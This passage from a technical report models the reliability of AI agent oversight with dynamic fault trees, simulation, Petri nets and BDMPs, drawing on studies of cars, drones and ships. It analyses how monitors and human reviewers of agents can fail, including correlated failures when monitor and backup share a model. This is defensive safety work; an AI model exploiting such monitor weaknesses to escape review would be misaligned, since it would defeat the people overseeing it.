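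Basgöze and colleagues added this method to Storm and tested it on a desktop computer, with a limit of five minutes per calculation. They began with 215 static trees, of which 161 were random and the rest included models of railway stations and of fire sprinklers in Australian shopping centres. Storm gave the same answers as two established programs, SCRAM and XFTA. For a single time point, SCRAM was faster than Storm on the larger trees, mainly because it orders the events in a way that produces smaller diagrams. For 10,000 time points, Storm was more than ten times as fast as either program on the larger trees, because it calculates 1,024 points at once.

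They then tested 124 dynamic trees. With modularization, Storm solved nearly all of them within a second, often several orders of magnitude faster than with one chain for the whole tree. An older form of modularization, which works only for modules directly below the top event, took up to 100 seconds on trees that the new version solved in 0.1 seconds.

These trees suited the method rather well. Basgöze and colleagues adapted 56 of the 124, 40 of them by inserting one small dynamic module into a large static tree. The other 68 came from a public collection and had at most 87 basic events. Some trees in the tests shrank to a single basic event, which means the whole tree was one dynamic module and the method couldn't reduce the computation. Basgöze and colleagues acknowledge that large dynamic modules limit the benefit.

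This is a problem for the agent and its monitor because the top gate is a priority-AND gate. Everything below it belongs to one dynamic module, however large the trees are. The analyst also can't replace a cold pair of monitors below that gate with a single basic event. The chain needs a constant hazard rate, but the pair's hazard rate starts at zero and rises as it becomes more likely that the backup is already in use.

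Both ideas remain in use. The method of Tolo and Andrews, described earlier, resembles modularization. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes software that combines faults and deliberate attacks in one tree, converts that tree to a dynamic fault tree, and passes the result to a solver such as Storm.

### Simulation and the cost of rare failures

Storm's chains need exponential failure times, and its trees in these tests leave out repair. Simulation can avoid both restrictions. In *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (2019), Budde, Biagi and colleagues give each part a clock set to a failure time, which can be drawn from any continuous distribution. When the clock reaches zero, the part fails and joins the queue for repair. A "repair box" repairs one part at a time, in a fixed order of priority.

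The program stores only the current state, so it can handle trees whose full Markov chain would be too large to store. One test tree has 42 nodes and about 3 × 10³⁸ states.

Estimating a small probability is difficult because it takes so many runs. By the formula used for the fuel tank, a probability of one in a million takes 100 million runs to estimate with a typical error of 10 per cent. Budde and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which the estimate must have a 95 per cent chance of being within 10 per cent of the true probability. Meeting it takes 384 million runs.

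Importance splitting, the copying method tried on the fuel tank, reduces this number. In the version with a fixed number of runs per stage, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Score every state by how close it is to failure, and choose some scores as thresholds.
2. Start a fixed number of runs from the beginning, and record what share of them reach the first threshold.
3. Save the states in which they reached it, start the same number of runs from those states, and record what share reach the next threshold.
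4. Repeat until some runs reach failure, then multiply the shares.

Budde and colleagues give an example with five runs per stage. Two of the first five reach the first threshold, three of the next five reach the second, and two of the last five fail. The estimated probability of failure is 2/5 × 3/5 × 2/5, or 0.096.

The savings are much larger for rare failures. If a failure with a probability of one in a million can be divided into six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, about 5,400 runs per stage give a typical error of 10 per cent. The total is 32,400 short runs, compared with 100 million full runs for the same error. The calculation is idealized, since it assumes that all the states saved at a threshold are equally likely to lead to failure.

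The scores usually come from an expert, and bad scores can waste most of the effort. Budde and colleagues instead derive them from the tree. A failed basic event scores 1 and a working one scores 0. An AND gate adds up the scores of its inputs, and an OR gate takes the highest. (The program rescales the scores so that large subtrees don't count for too much.) For a priority-AND gate, the right-hand input lowers the score if it fails first. The program would therefore copy runs in which the monitor has broken down before any harm, but not runs in which the agent did harm while the monitor was working.

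They tested 26 repairable trees from seven families, three of them based on railway equipment, and gave plain simulation and splitting the same computing time. In one family of voting gates, they estimated the share of time the system is down. When the true value was about 0.0008, splitting gave a confidence interval only about a tenth narrower than plain simulation. At 0.00002, its interval was about half as wide. At 0.0000005, plain simulation produced no usable interval in ten three-hour attempts, while splitting produced five.

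Plain simulation sometimes worked better when failures were fairly common, because copying runs takes time and the copies share part of their history. The best number of copies also varied from tree to tree with no clear pattern. A method for choosing the number automatically gave no usable results in any test that estimated the chance of failure before a deadline. The analyst may therefore still have to try several settings, although the scoring is automatic.

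Simulation also needs a rule for every choice the fault tree leaves open. When two gates compete for one spare, Storm can report a range of probabilities, but a simulator has to give the spare to one of them.

### Scores that take account of the clocks

Counting failed parts gives little information about a rare failure that depends on exact timing. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a backup battery and a mains supply. The battery fails between 9.8 and 12 time units after each replacement, the replacement takes at most 0.1 time units, and the mains supply lasts up to 20. The system goes down only if the mains supply fails while the battery is being replaced.

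Ordinary splitting gives every run the same score at the start, because everything works, even though the simulator has already drawn the failure times. If the battery will fail at 9.9 and the mains supply at 19.9, a second battery could fail just before the mains supply does, but if the times are 11.5 and 19, the second battery will still be working. Dengler and colleagues calculate backwards from failure to find which clock readings can lead to it after one more event, after two, and so on. A run's score depends on the smallest number of events that could still lead to failure.

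Their main test is a tree with four basic events, in which the top event requires seven failures and three repairs in the right order. They estimated the top event's probability at 5.2 in ten million from 318 million plain runs, which took 30 hours. The table shows what each method achieved in 30 minutes. "Depth" is the number of events that the program traced back from failure.

| Method | Runs | Estimate, in ten-millionths | Margin of error |
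|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 5.4 million | 1.8 | ±3.6 |
| Splitting that ignores the clocks | 321,000 | 7.1 | ±7.0 |
| Time-sensitive splitting, depth 10 | 335,000 | 4.3 | ±1.4 |
| Time-sensitive splitting, depth 22 | 152,000 | 11 | ±4.6 |

Ordinary splitting had a wider margin of error than plain simulation, which uses no splitting. But plain simulation's margin makes it look more precise than it was, because its estimate amounts to a single failure in 5.4 million runs, when the true probability implies about three. The new method clearly did best at depth 10, but at depth 22 it ran more slowly and its interval missed the true value.

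Dengler and colleagues point out that they designed this tree to suit their method and used only uniform distributions. They also call the margins of error unsound, because the usual formula isn't reliable for such rare events, but they know of no sound alternative that is informative. The results are a good reason to include timing in the scores, but we can't tell from one small tree how large the gain would be elsewhere.

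Splitting also can't help much if a failure depends on one extreme draw, such as an unusually short lifetime. For those cases Dengler and colleagues suggest importance sampling, the weighting method used for the tank's sticking valve. Porotsky (2016) explains in *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees* that each run's weight in a dynamic tree has to depend on when each part failed. If a part outlasts the job, its exact failure time doesn't matter, and the weight uses only the probability of surviving that long.

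Porotsky's example has four parts that can't be repaired, with average lifetimes of 1,000 to 4,000 times the length of the job. He halves each part's chance of surviving the job, so each fails in about half of the simulated runs. From 100,000 weighted runs he estimates a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴. A billion unweighted runs produced no failures, which is unsurprising at a rate of about one failure per 30 trillion runs.

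### What agent data would break

The table lists the assumptions behind each method as these studies used it.

| Method | Failure times | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain in Storm | Exponential | No |
| Modularization | Exponential in dynamic parts, any in static parts | No |
| Splitting (Budde and colleagues) | Any continuous distribution | Yes |
| Time-sensitive splitting (Dengler and colleagues) | Uniform in the tests | Yes |
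| Importance sampling (Porotsky) | Any continuous distribution | No |

All five require the failure distributions, and a company that has just started using an agent has few records to estimate them from. Suppose it has seen two monitor breakdowns in 200 hours of operation. The best estimate of the hazard rate is 0.01 per hour, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.0012 to 0.036. For a cold pair of monitors over ten hours, the probability of losing both could be anywhere from 0.00007 to 0.051. The range is this wide because the pair fails only after two breakdowns, which makes the probability roughly proportional to the square of the rate. Storm's guaranteed bounds don't account for this uncertainty, since they are calculated for a given rate.

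Storm can treat a rate as an unknown and check a range of values at once. But Hensel and colleagues note that with continuous-time chains this doesn't work for questions with a time limit, such as the probability of failure within ten hours. For those questions, the analyst has to repeat the calculation with several rates and should report the range of results.

The assumption that failure times are exponential is also doubtful for agents. An agent may fill its context after a fairly predictable number of steps, which a simulation could represent directly if someone has measured how long the context takes to fill. An error in the context may also make further errors more likely. A Markov chain can represent this with an extra state, "error in the context", that has its own hazard rate, but agent logs would be needed to check whether a few such states are enough.

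The assumption that parts fail independently may cause larger errors. If the main monitor and its backup run the same model, an input that causes one to fail will probably cause the other to fail too. If the cause of one breakdown in ten also disables the backup, the cold pair's failure probability over ten hours rises from 0.0047 to 0.0137. Including this in the chain takes only one extra transition, straight from "main monitor in use" to "both broken down", but it is hard to find out whether the share is one in ten or nine in ten.

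An analyst might be able to avoid these assumptions by applying ordinary splitting to the agent itself. This needs only a score and a way to restart from a saved state, which for an agent means restoring its files and databases as well as its context. Time-sensitive splitting wouldn't work, because it uses failure times that the simulator has drawn in advance, and an agent has none. But agent runs would be much slower than simulated ones. The 30-hour simulation by Dengler and colleagues completed about 3,000 runs a second. If each of the 32,400 short runs in the idealized example took an agent an hour, they would add up to 3.7 years of running time.

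## Petri nets and Boolean logic driven Markov processes as alternatives

After a mistake, a company can often roll an agent back to a saved state and let it try again, perhaps dozens of times in one job. Storm's dynamic fault trees can't represent this loop because they leave out repair. Monti and Budde's repairable trees can, and two other kinds of model also include repair. A Petri net shows the events that move a system from one condition to another, without using a tree. A Boolean logic driven Markov process (BDMP) is a fault tree with a small Markov chain at each leaf.

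### Places, tokens and transitions

The places in a Petri net, drawn as circles, stand for conditions such as "agent working". Tokens, drawn as dots inside the circles, show which conditions hold now. Transitions, drawn as bars, are events. When a transition fires, it takes tokens from its input places and puts tokens in its output places. It can fire only if every input place holds enough tokens. An inhibitor arc blocks a transition while a place holds a set number of tokens or more.

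In a generalised stochastic Petri net (GSPN), a timed transition fires after an exponentially distributed delay, and an immediate transition fires as soon as it can. If several immediate transitions compete, their weights determine the probability that each one fires. For example, if a transition with a weight of 7 competes with one with a weight of 3, the first fires 70% of the time. Eisentraut, Hermanns and colleagues describe these rules as a "token game", from which a program typically derives a Markov chain whose states are the arrangements of the tokens.

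### Five agents and one reviewer

Suppose five agents share one human reviewer. The net has five places: "working", "hidden error", "waiting for review", "under review" and "reviewer free". It starts with five tokens in "working" and one in "reviewer free". Four transitions form the loop:

1. An agent errs (timed). A token moves from "working" to "hidden error".
2. The monitor catches the error (timed). The token moves to "waiting for review", and the agent stops.
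3. The review starts (immediate). The transition takes one token from "waiting for review" and the token from "reviewer free", and puts one in "under review".
4. The reviewer rolls the agent back (timed). The transition takes the token from "under review", and puts one in "working" and one in "reviewer free".

The reviewer's single token creates the queue. While it is away from "reviewer free", no other review can start.

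As an invented example, suppose each working agent errs at a rate of 0.1 per hour, the monitor catches errors immediately, and a review with rollback takes an hour on average. The chain then gives these long-run averages.

| Agents sharing the reviewer | Time from error to return to work | Share of agents at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 hours | 91% |
| 5 | 1.5 hours | 87% |
| 10 | 2.7 hours | 79% |
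| 20 | 10.0 hours | 50% |

The reviewer can handle one error an hour, which is what ten agents produce if they work all the time. Agents beyond the tenth mostly lengthen the queue.

The company could pause all working agents whenever two others are waiting for review. An inhibitor arc from "waiting for review" to the first transition represents this rule, since a paused agent can't err. With 20 agents, the rule cuts the average delay from 10.0 hours to 2.4, and the average number of working agents falls only from 10.0 to 9.3.

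A rolled-back agent may also repeat its mistake, because it is the same model with much the same context. The analyst can add two immediate transitions after the rollback: "resumes work", with a weight of 7, and "repeats the error", with a weight of 3, which sends the agent back to the queue. With ten agents and no pausing rule, the average time from an error to a return to work rises from 2.7 hours to 5.5, because the repeated errors also take up the reviewer's time.

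The drawing of the net stays the same size however many agents there are. If catching an error takes time, as in the full net, 20 agents give a chain of 231 states, compared with more than 23 billion if the chain tracked each agent separately. Storm reduces the number of states in the same way when monitors are identical. The reduction works only if the agents are alike, so an agent with riskier permissions would need its own places.

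### Fault trees with triggers

*A new formalism that combines advantages of fault-trees and Markov models* (Bouissou and Bon, 2003) introduced Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs) as dynamic models that are nearly as easy to read and build as fault trees. Each leaf of the tree typically has two modes, idle and required, with a Markov chain for each. A backup generator, for example, might fail at a rate of 0.002 per hour when required and never when idle. Other leaves represent failures on demand, which occur with a fixed probability at the moment a component becomes required, such as when a generator won't start.

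A trigger, drawn as a dotted arrow, controls the modes. In *Dix petits problèmes de modélisation*, Bouissou (2005) explains that demand passes down the tree from the top, but gets past a trigger's target only while the trigger's origin has failed. Repairing the origin makes the target idle again.

For one agent and its reviewer, the top event is permanent harm. It is an AND gate with two inputs:

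- "Error present", a leaf that fails at 0.1 per hour and has a repair rate of 1 per hour, which stands for the rollback.
- "Review fails", an OR gate over two leaves. The reviewer approves the error by mistake, with probability 0.05 on demand, or the damage becomes permanent before the rollback, at 0.25 per hour.

A trigger runs from "error present" to "review fails". Until the agent makes an error, the reviewer's part of the tree is idle and nothing in it can fail. An error switches that part to required, and a rollback returns it to idle until the next error. The chance that an error does permanent harm is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.2), or 0.24. Over ten errors, the chance of permanent harm is 0.94. A tree without repair would give only 0.24, because it covers only the first error.

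A trigger can also represent feedback. In the first example of an agent and its monitor, the agent's hazard rate rose tenfold once the monitor was down. A trigger from the monitor's breakdown to the agent's leaf can model this by switching the leaf from a mode with a rate of 0.01 per hour to one with a rate of 0.1 per hour. Bouissou uses the same pattern for machines that take over the load of broken ones.

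The shared reviewer is harder to model. The analyst could draw one copy of the tree for each agent, but each copy would then have its own reviewer. If two agents err at the same moment and we ignore mistaken approvals, the chance of at least one permanent error is 0.36 with two reviewers and 0.47 with a single reviewer who takes the agents in turn.

EDF's software offers a way around this. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (Bouissou, 2017) assigns two parts of a power system to one repairman, so work on one has to wait for the other. The University of Twente's *BDMP Input Format* also lists a leaf for a batch of identical parts with a limited number of repairmen. The leaf fails when too few parts are working, which would suit a company that needs at least three agents running. But the leaf has only one output for the whole batch, so it can't start a separate deadline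 for each agent's error.

Another feature of the software could prevent the model from showing any queue. Once one input of an OR gate has failed, the program blocks failures of the others unless they matter elsewhere in the tree. This saves a lot of computation, and it is realistic for a machine that stops when it breaks. But if the top event is "some agent is in error", then after one agent makes an error, the other four would make none in the model until the reviewer had fixed it. The analyst can switch off the blocking for particular gates or leaves, and would have to do so for agents that work in parallel.

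### Tests on common systems

Bouissou, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs*, tested several programs on a BDMP with 81 leaves that models the emergency power supply of a French nuclear plant. They also removed all repairs from the model and translated it into a dynamic fault tree, which Storm solved with 16,386 states. The failure rates are fictitious but realistic in size. The table gives the probability of losing power within 10,000 hours.

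| Method | Repair | Probability | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDMP, search for failure sequences | Yes | 0.000038 | 3 minutes |
| BDMP, simulation | Yes | 0.000038 | 82 minutes |
| Cut sets with repair, order mostly ignored | Yes | 0.000135 | 19 seconds |
| BDMP, search for failure sequences | No | 0.359 | 32 seconds |
| Dynamic fault tree in Storm | No | 0.360 | 17 seconds |
| Cut sets, order ignored | No | 0.407 | Under 1 second |

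Leaving repair out of the model raises the calculated probability from about one in 26,000 to more than one in three. For a system like this one, a model without repair is useless over long periods, however well it handles order. Ignoring order makes the probability calculated with repair about 3.5 times too high. The most important cut sets contain four or five failures. Five failures can be arranged in 120 orders, but in a typical case only two of those are possible.

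Without repair, the BDMP and the dynamic fault tree give nearly the same results. Bouissou and Khan's group write that Storm's results always lie within the bounds from the sequence search. In their figures, this is true only at 10,000 hours, but the discrepancies at 100 and 1,000 hours are about 1 per cent. Because they derived the fault tree from the BDMP, the test is a good check on the translation but doesn't show which model is easier to build.

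Brissaud and Oliveira (2015), in *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand*, compared Petri nets with static fault trees, Markov chains and simplified formulas. They modelled a safety system with up to three channels, regular tests and repair. For one version with two channels, the Petri net and the Markov chain both gave a failure probability of 0.0283, the fault tree 0.0293 and the formulas 0.0325. The Petri net needed 100 million simulated histories, which took at least 40 minutes.

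They conclude that the choice of method should depend on the system and the modelling effort, since the results are so similar. But they assume that repair staff are always available. A static tree might be good enough for an agent with its own reviewer, which fits that assumption, but twenty agents sharing one reviewer would not fit it. Neither of these studies tests Petri nets, BDMPs and dynamic fault trees together, so comparing them has to rest partly on how each method works.

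### Readability and ambiguity

The usual argument for trees is that engineers can read them. Brissaud and Oliveira rate fault trees as easy for engineers and Petri nets as "reserved to specialists", though they base these ratings on their own experience. For two channels, their fault tree has nine basic events and their Petri net has 16 places. When Junges and colleagues translated a dynamic fault tree with 107 nodes into a Petri net, the net had 273 places and 303 transitions. It had no loops because each transition could fire only once.

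These examples favour trees because they are about combinations of causes. The reviewer net has five places and four transitions, and a reader can easily trace an agent's path around it. A tree for the same process has to represent the return to work indirectly, as the repair of a failure.

Familiarity gives dynamic trees only a limited advantage. Zeller and Montrone of Siemens say in *Combination of Component Fault Trees and Markov Chains* (2021) that industry rarely uses dynamic fault trees because safety experts need training first and have no established way to convert their existing models. *An integrated modelling framework for complex systems safety analysis* describes both dynamic fault trees and Boolean logic driven Markov processes (BDMPs) as mostly limited to academic or small-scale use. EDF is an exception. It has applied BDMPs to many electrical, hydraulic and information systems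 since 2003, but the largest model that the sequence search had handled there by 2020 had about 300 basic events.

As in modularization, Zeller and Montrone use Markov chains only for the components that need them. But an event that affects several parts of the tree can be an input to a chain only if it affects the top event solely through that chain. A shared reviewer affects every agent, so one chain would have to include the reviewer and all the agents.

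Schilling objects that methods of this general kind often use the tree only as a drawing and give up cut set analysis, one of the tree's main benefits. The objection is weaker against BDMPs, because the sequence search also lists the most probable ways to fail, and it found 1,266 of them for the power supply.

All three leave some ambiguity. In *Revisiting GSPNs*, Katoen describes nets in which the order of two separate events determines whether a conflict arises. Such a net doesn't define a single Markov chain until the analyst adds weights. If two kinds of agent have separate places in the reviewer net and wait for the same reviewer, the problem is simpler and resembles the earlier contest for a backup monitor. The analyst still has to decide which goes first, but here the diagram shows the decision.

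BDMPs need similar decisions. According to RWTH Aachen's *Paper at EDCC 2020*, Khan, Katoen and Bouissou translated them into Petri nets and used priorities to settle the order in which errors spread. Repair adds another choice for priority-AND gates. In Twente's format, a failed gate can recover when its left input does, when its right input does, when either does, or when both do. If a monitor breaks down and customer records are then deleted, the first option would clear the failure as soon as the monitor restarts, even though the records are still missing. The second would clear it when somebody restores the records, which is what the company cares about.

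### Matching the model to the agent run

Review queues are the strongest reason to use a Petri net, especially if many similar agents run in parallel. A Petri net can also represent retry limits well. A place called "retries left" can start with three tokens and lose one at each rollback, and an inhibitor arc can prevent a handover to a person until the place is empty. With several agents, each would need its own place, because otherwise they would all share one allowance.

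A BDMP is the better choice if each agent has its own reviewer and the analyst mainly wants to know which combinations of faults defeat the safeguards. It can include a backup monitor and its repair, and the diagram will still look familiar to a safety engineer. A dynamic fault tree without repair is enough when the analysis can stop at the first harmful event, such as an agent emailing a password to a stranger.

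Many companies will have both a queue and a complicated set of safeguards. EDF's software lets a BDMP interact with a Petri net, so the BDMP could model the monitors and login servers while the Petri net models the reviewer's queue. Fewer programs can solve the combined model, and the analyst may have to fall back on simulation, which took 82 minutes for the power supply even without such a queue.

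## Studies of automated cars, drones, ships and robots, 2010s to 2026

Like AI agents, automated vehicles act without waiting for a person's approval, often have a separate monitor that checks what they do, and in many cases can fall back on a simpler mode when something breaks. Engineers have modeled these features in fault trees, and the most detailed example is for a car.

Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues analysed the part of an automated car that decides where to drive in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019). The team came from BMW and RWTH Aachen University. In their model, one block of software builds a picture of the surroundings from cameras and radar, another plans a path, and a third controls the engine and brakes. The driver may not be paying attention, so the car has to keep driving safely for perhaps ten seconds after a fault. The top event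 is that the car follows an unsafe path.

### Three designs for an automated car

They compared three ways of surviving a fault:

- Three copies of the perception and planning software run at once, and a voter overrules any single copy that goes wrong.
- A full-featured "nominal path" drives the car while a simpler, more carefully built "safety path" runs alongside it. A checker gives control to the safety path if the planned route falls outside the range that the safety path considers safe.
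- A main path detects its own hardware faults and reports them to a switch, which then starts a fallback path that has been idle until that moment.

After a changeover in the second or third design, the car is degraded, meaning that it still drives safely but with fewer functions.

Each fault tree has three layers. The top layer describes which combinations of failed blocks make the car unsafe, the middle layer how each block can fail, and the bottom layer covers the hardware. A program joins the layers with functional dependencies, so when a computer fails, every block that runs on it fails too. The engineers can try a different hardware layout just by reassigning blocks to different computers, and the program rebuilds the tree in milliseconds.

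The cold fallback needs a spare gate, and the switch needs a priority-AND gate because its failure matters only if it comes first.

The computers' safety mechanisms were harder to model. Most computer faults in the model are transient, and a restart clears them. A safety mechanism catches most of these faults, but it can also break down and let them through. Ghadhab and colleagues use a sequence enforcer for this instead of a priority-AND gate. Once a working mechanism had caught the first fault, a priority-AND gate would stay fail-safe for good, even though another fault could arrive after the mechanism had broken down.

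The disputes over what the gates mean hardly affect these trees, because no two gates compete for a spare and the order in which dependencies pass on failures does not change the results.

### How the designs ranked

The failure rates are assumptions. Sensors, actuators and control units each fail once in ten million hours. An ordinary driver-assistance computer has a permanent fault once in 100,000 hours and a transient fault once in 10,000 hours. Its safety mechanism catches between 60 and 99 per cent of faults, depending on the standard it is built to.

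The first two columns of results give probabilities over 10,000 hours of driving. The last column is calculated with no time limit and no repairs, and a car that fails without degrading first counts as zero hours.

| Design | Car fails | Car loses full function | Average time degraded before failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies and a voter, three computers | 0.016 | 0.016 | No degraded mode |
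| Nominal and safety path, three computers | 0.010 | 0.052 | 230,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path, two computers | 0.012 | 0.052 | 21,000 hours |
| Main path and cold fallback, two computers | 0.010 | 0.016 | 160,000 hours |
| Nominal and safety path, one computer | 0.060 | 0.060 | None |

Putting both paths on one computer defeats the purpose of having two paths. The voting design fails as soon as two copies fail, so it does worse than the three-computer design with a safety path, which runs that path on two computers and survives until all three have failed.

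The two best designs are equally likely to fail, but the one with the safety path loses full function about three times as often. This is because its nominal path has the weakest safety mechanism, which misses 40 per cent of faults. Missed permanent faults alone occur at 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which gives a probability of 0.039 over 10,000 hours. A customer would notice this difference. Ghadhab and colleagues point out that static fault trees can't produce most of their measures of degraded driving.

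They also tested a rule that a degraded car may drive for only one more hour. The rule makes almost no difference to the two best designs, because nearly all their failures happen to cars that were never degraded. Many of these failures come from parts without a backup. All four actuators have to work, and at the assumed rate there is a 0.004 chance that one fails within 10,000 hours, however many computers the car has. Two larger versions, with five and eight driver-assistance computers, had a failure probability of 0.017, partly because they also had seven actuators that all had to work.

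Ghadhab and colleagues warn that the rates don't necessarily reflect reality or any BMW system, and that the ranking is not a recommendation. The results support this warning, since even the best designs fail about once in a million hours, which is a hundred times the limit the paper gives for the strictest class of car safety. The actuators alone would fail at forty times that limit.

The trees have between 168 and 305 elements, and their Markov chains have between 193 and 5.2 million states. Storm took at most half a minute for each step on every tree except the largest. For that tree, it took 34 minutes to build the chain and 50 minutes to calculate the slowest measure. With an allowed error of 1 per cent, Storm could calculate the failure probability in 12 seconds from 4 per cent of the states.

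### Wrong decisions by working software

All of these results assume that the software blocks have no faults of their own. The tree therefore omits failures in which the hardware works but the perception software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow.

This assumption makes the voting design in particular look safer than it is. Suppose each of the three copies of the software chooses a dangerous path in 1% of situations. If the copies err independently, the probability that at least two are wrong at once is about 0.0003. If a fifth of the errors come from a weakness that all three share, the probability is about 0.0022, or about seven times as high. The shared fraction may be much larger than a fifth, as it may be for a monitor and a backup that run the same model.

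Zeller and Montrone include a missed obstacle in their model of emergency braking for a radio-controlled car. Each of the car's two ultrasonic sensors has a "false-negative" basic event with a rate of one per 20,000 hours. A constant rate is reasonable for a sensor that breaks at random, but a sensor that can't detect a soft material will miss it every time, and so will the identical sensor next to it.

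Another project uses a car's fault tree while the car is driving. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) converts the tree into a behaviour tree, a kind of program that works through a list of conditions and actions. AND gates become nodes that check their inputs one after another. The paper calls the result dynamic, but this order is only the order of checking, so a node would give the same answer whether a monitor broke down before or after the harm.

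### Drones

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, 2026) deals with unreliable decisions more directly. Its drones search for missing people, and a planner that nobody can fully verify divides the work among them. A separate hardware monitor sits between the planner and the flight controls. If a motor weakens, for example, the monitor limits the drone's speed and alerts the other drones, which take over its more demanding tasks.

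They use a static fault tree for collisions, without probabilities, and a Markov chain with three states for a single drone: normal, degraded and crashed. The flight computer has an assumed fault rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the monitor catches a share C of its faults. The monitor's own hardware adds 10⁻⁸ per hour. To keep crashes below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the design has to satisfy

10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷,

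so C must be above 0.9991. In other words, the monitor may miss at most nine faults in 10,000.

Giacomossi and colleagues apply the same share, 99.91 per cent, to dangerous routes from the planner. That meets the limit only if the planner produces such a route less than once in about 9,000 hours. If it produced one every ten hours, dangerous routes would get past the monitor at 900 times the permitted rate. A monitor that catches 99.91 per cent of computer faults also may not catch the same share of dangerous routes.

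The chain leaves out the possibility that a degraded drone crashes on its way home. The paper puts the chance of a second fault during a ten-minute return at no more than 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and wrongly describes this as below the threshold. However, this chance applies only after a first fault, and multiplying it by the rate of first faults gives 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is small enough to ignore.

Timing is a more serious problem. The monitor has 50 milliseconds to detect a fault and 50 to respond. When a motor fails, the drone starts to roll, and beyond 30 degrees it may be impossible to recover. The paper's estimate of the time to reach that angle is 80 to 150 milliseconds. Its figures for a typical drone give a roll acceleration of 120 radians per second squared, and its formula then gives √(2 × 0.524/120), or 93 milliseconds. A monitor that took its full 100 milliseconds would be 7 milliseconds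 too late. The three-state chain can't show this, because it treats every detected fault as contained. The design is also still on paper, without flight tests.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* applies dynamic fault trees to a laboratory quadcopter that receives its route over Wi-Fi. The researchers drew three fault trees by hand, one of which shows how the drone might injure somebody. Their program adds known weaknesses in the drone's software to these trees, producing dynamic trees of 26 to 990 nodes. The dynamic trees can include events that must occur in order, but not spare gates, because the researchers consider the meaning of spare gates unsettled when a tree mixes accidents with attacks.

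The failure rates are the weak point of the analysis. The rates for attacks come from public estimates of how likely people are to exploit each weakness within 30 days. The rates for faults are examples, and "miscalculation" by the software is a single basic event. In the printed example, a damaged rotor has a probability of 0.7 in the hand-drawn tree and a hazard rate of 0.7 in the dynamic one. The attack rates are per second. If the rotor's rate is also per second, the rotor would last 1.4 seconds on average. A weakness with a 10 per cent chance of exploitation in 30 days has a rate of 0.00000004 per second, so adding it would hardly change the result. The researchers recommend using the drone's mean time to failure only to compare configurations, but even a comparison needs all the rates in the same units.

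### Ships and robots

If an automated ship gets into trouble, its fallback may be a person on shore. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) cites the *Fault Tree Handbook*, a handbook of human reliability, and several system-theoretic analyses, which treat safety as a problem of control instead of broken parts. This mixture makes sense because a fault tree can include a lost radio link as a basic event, but modeling a handover also requires a curve for how long the person takes to act.

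The engineer in the earlier recovery example has a 19 per cent chance of not having acted after 20 minutes. If she were responsible for a ship 20 minutes from running aground, and the link were down 5 per cent of the time, the handover would fail 23 per cent of the time.

*Dynamic Fault Tree Generation and Quantitative Analysis of System Reliability* (Chu, Yang and Chen, 2024) mentions a framework by Yakymets and colleagues that builds fault trees for robots from an early design. Chu, Yang and Chen's own program generates dynamic fault trees with spare gates, dependencies and priority-AND gates, but they test it on a battery management system, not a robot.

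Chu and colleagues find failure modes by negating each function in the design, so "transmit information" becomes "information transmission failure". For a robot arm that has to pick up a box, this method would produce "fails to pick up the box" but not "picks up the wrong box" or "hits somebody on the way", which are the failures that matter most when a machine chooses its own actions.

### What carries over to language-model agents

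Fallback and degraded modes also apply well to AI agents. After a fault, a company might replace an agent with a simpler one or withdraw the agent's permission to change files. The gates for the car's cold fallback and its switch can represent the replacement.

The car study's measures can also help a company that uses AI agents decide what to fix. Suppose 40 of its 10,000 agent jobs end in harm, and the main agent was still in charge in 36 of those 40. Limiting how long the simpler agent may run could then prevent at most the other four, so the company would do better to work on detecting the main agent's errors.

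The comparison with cars is weaker for detection. The car's main path reports its own hardware faults, but an agent that has misunderstood an instruction usually reports no fault, so the switch gets no signal. The drones' monitor is a better model because it checks the planner from outside, comparing numbers such as speed and battery voltage with fixed limits. A program can do the same for an agent's spending or the folders it may open, but no comparable limit can determine whether an email is misleading.

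The company would also find it difficult to show that an agent's monitor is as good as the drones' monitor has to be. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than nine errors in 10,000, the company would have to test it on about 3,300 errors without a single miss. Those errors would also have to resemble the ones the agent will make.

A company could rebuild an AI agent's tree from the running system, as the quadcopter's program does. That program takes about 15 minutes to list the software components, look up their weaknesses and calculate a new result. An agent's tools and permissions also change often, and a program can read them from the agent's settings. A person would still have to decide which harms to put at the top of the tree.

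Language model agents have no real counterpart to component failure rates. *Developing 3D Virtual Safety Risk Terrain for UAS Operations* (2023) lists three sources of failure rates for drones: accident records, expert opinion and reliability data on the parts. A company can collect accident records and expert opinion for its agents, and it can get ordinary failure rates for the servers they run on. But while a manufacturer can run a thousand motors until they break and expect the next thousand to behave similarly, a language model doesn't wear out, and its error rate on one task may be a poor guide to its error rate on another.

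## When timing changes the conclusion enough to pay for itself

With error rates this uncertain, a company may not need to model order and timing. A static tree is easier to build and check, and the error from ignoring order is often smaller than the error in the rates. A dynamic tree is worth the extra work when the static tree understates the risk, or when a more accurate estimate would change what the company does.

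### Ignoring order

Replacing a priority-AND gate with an AND gate can only raise the gate's failure probability, because every history that makes the first gate fail also makes the second one fail. The error is easy to calculate when n events have identical, independent failure times. Let F(t) be the probability that any one of them has occurred by time t. All n have then occurred with probability F(t)ⁿ. The n! possible orders are equally likely, and the priority-AND gate accepts only one of them, so

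P(all n occur in the required order by time t) = F(t)ⁿ / n!

The AND gate's figure is therefore too high by a factor of 2 for two events, 6 for three and 24 for four. The factor is nearly the same with unequal constant rates, as long as every event is unlikely during the job. Treating cold backups as if they ran all the time also makes the static figure too high, by a factor of about 24 for a main part and three backups.

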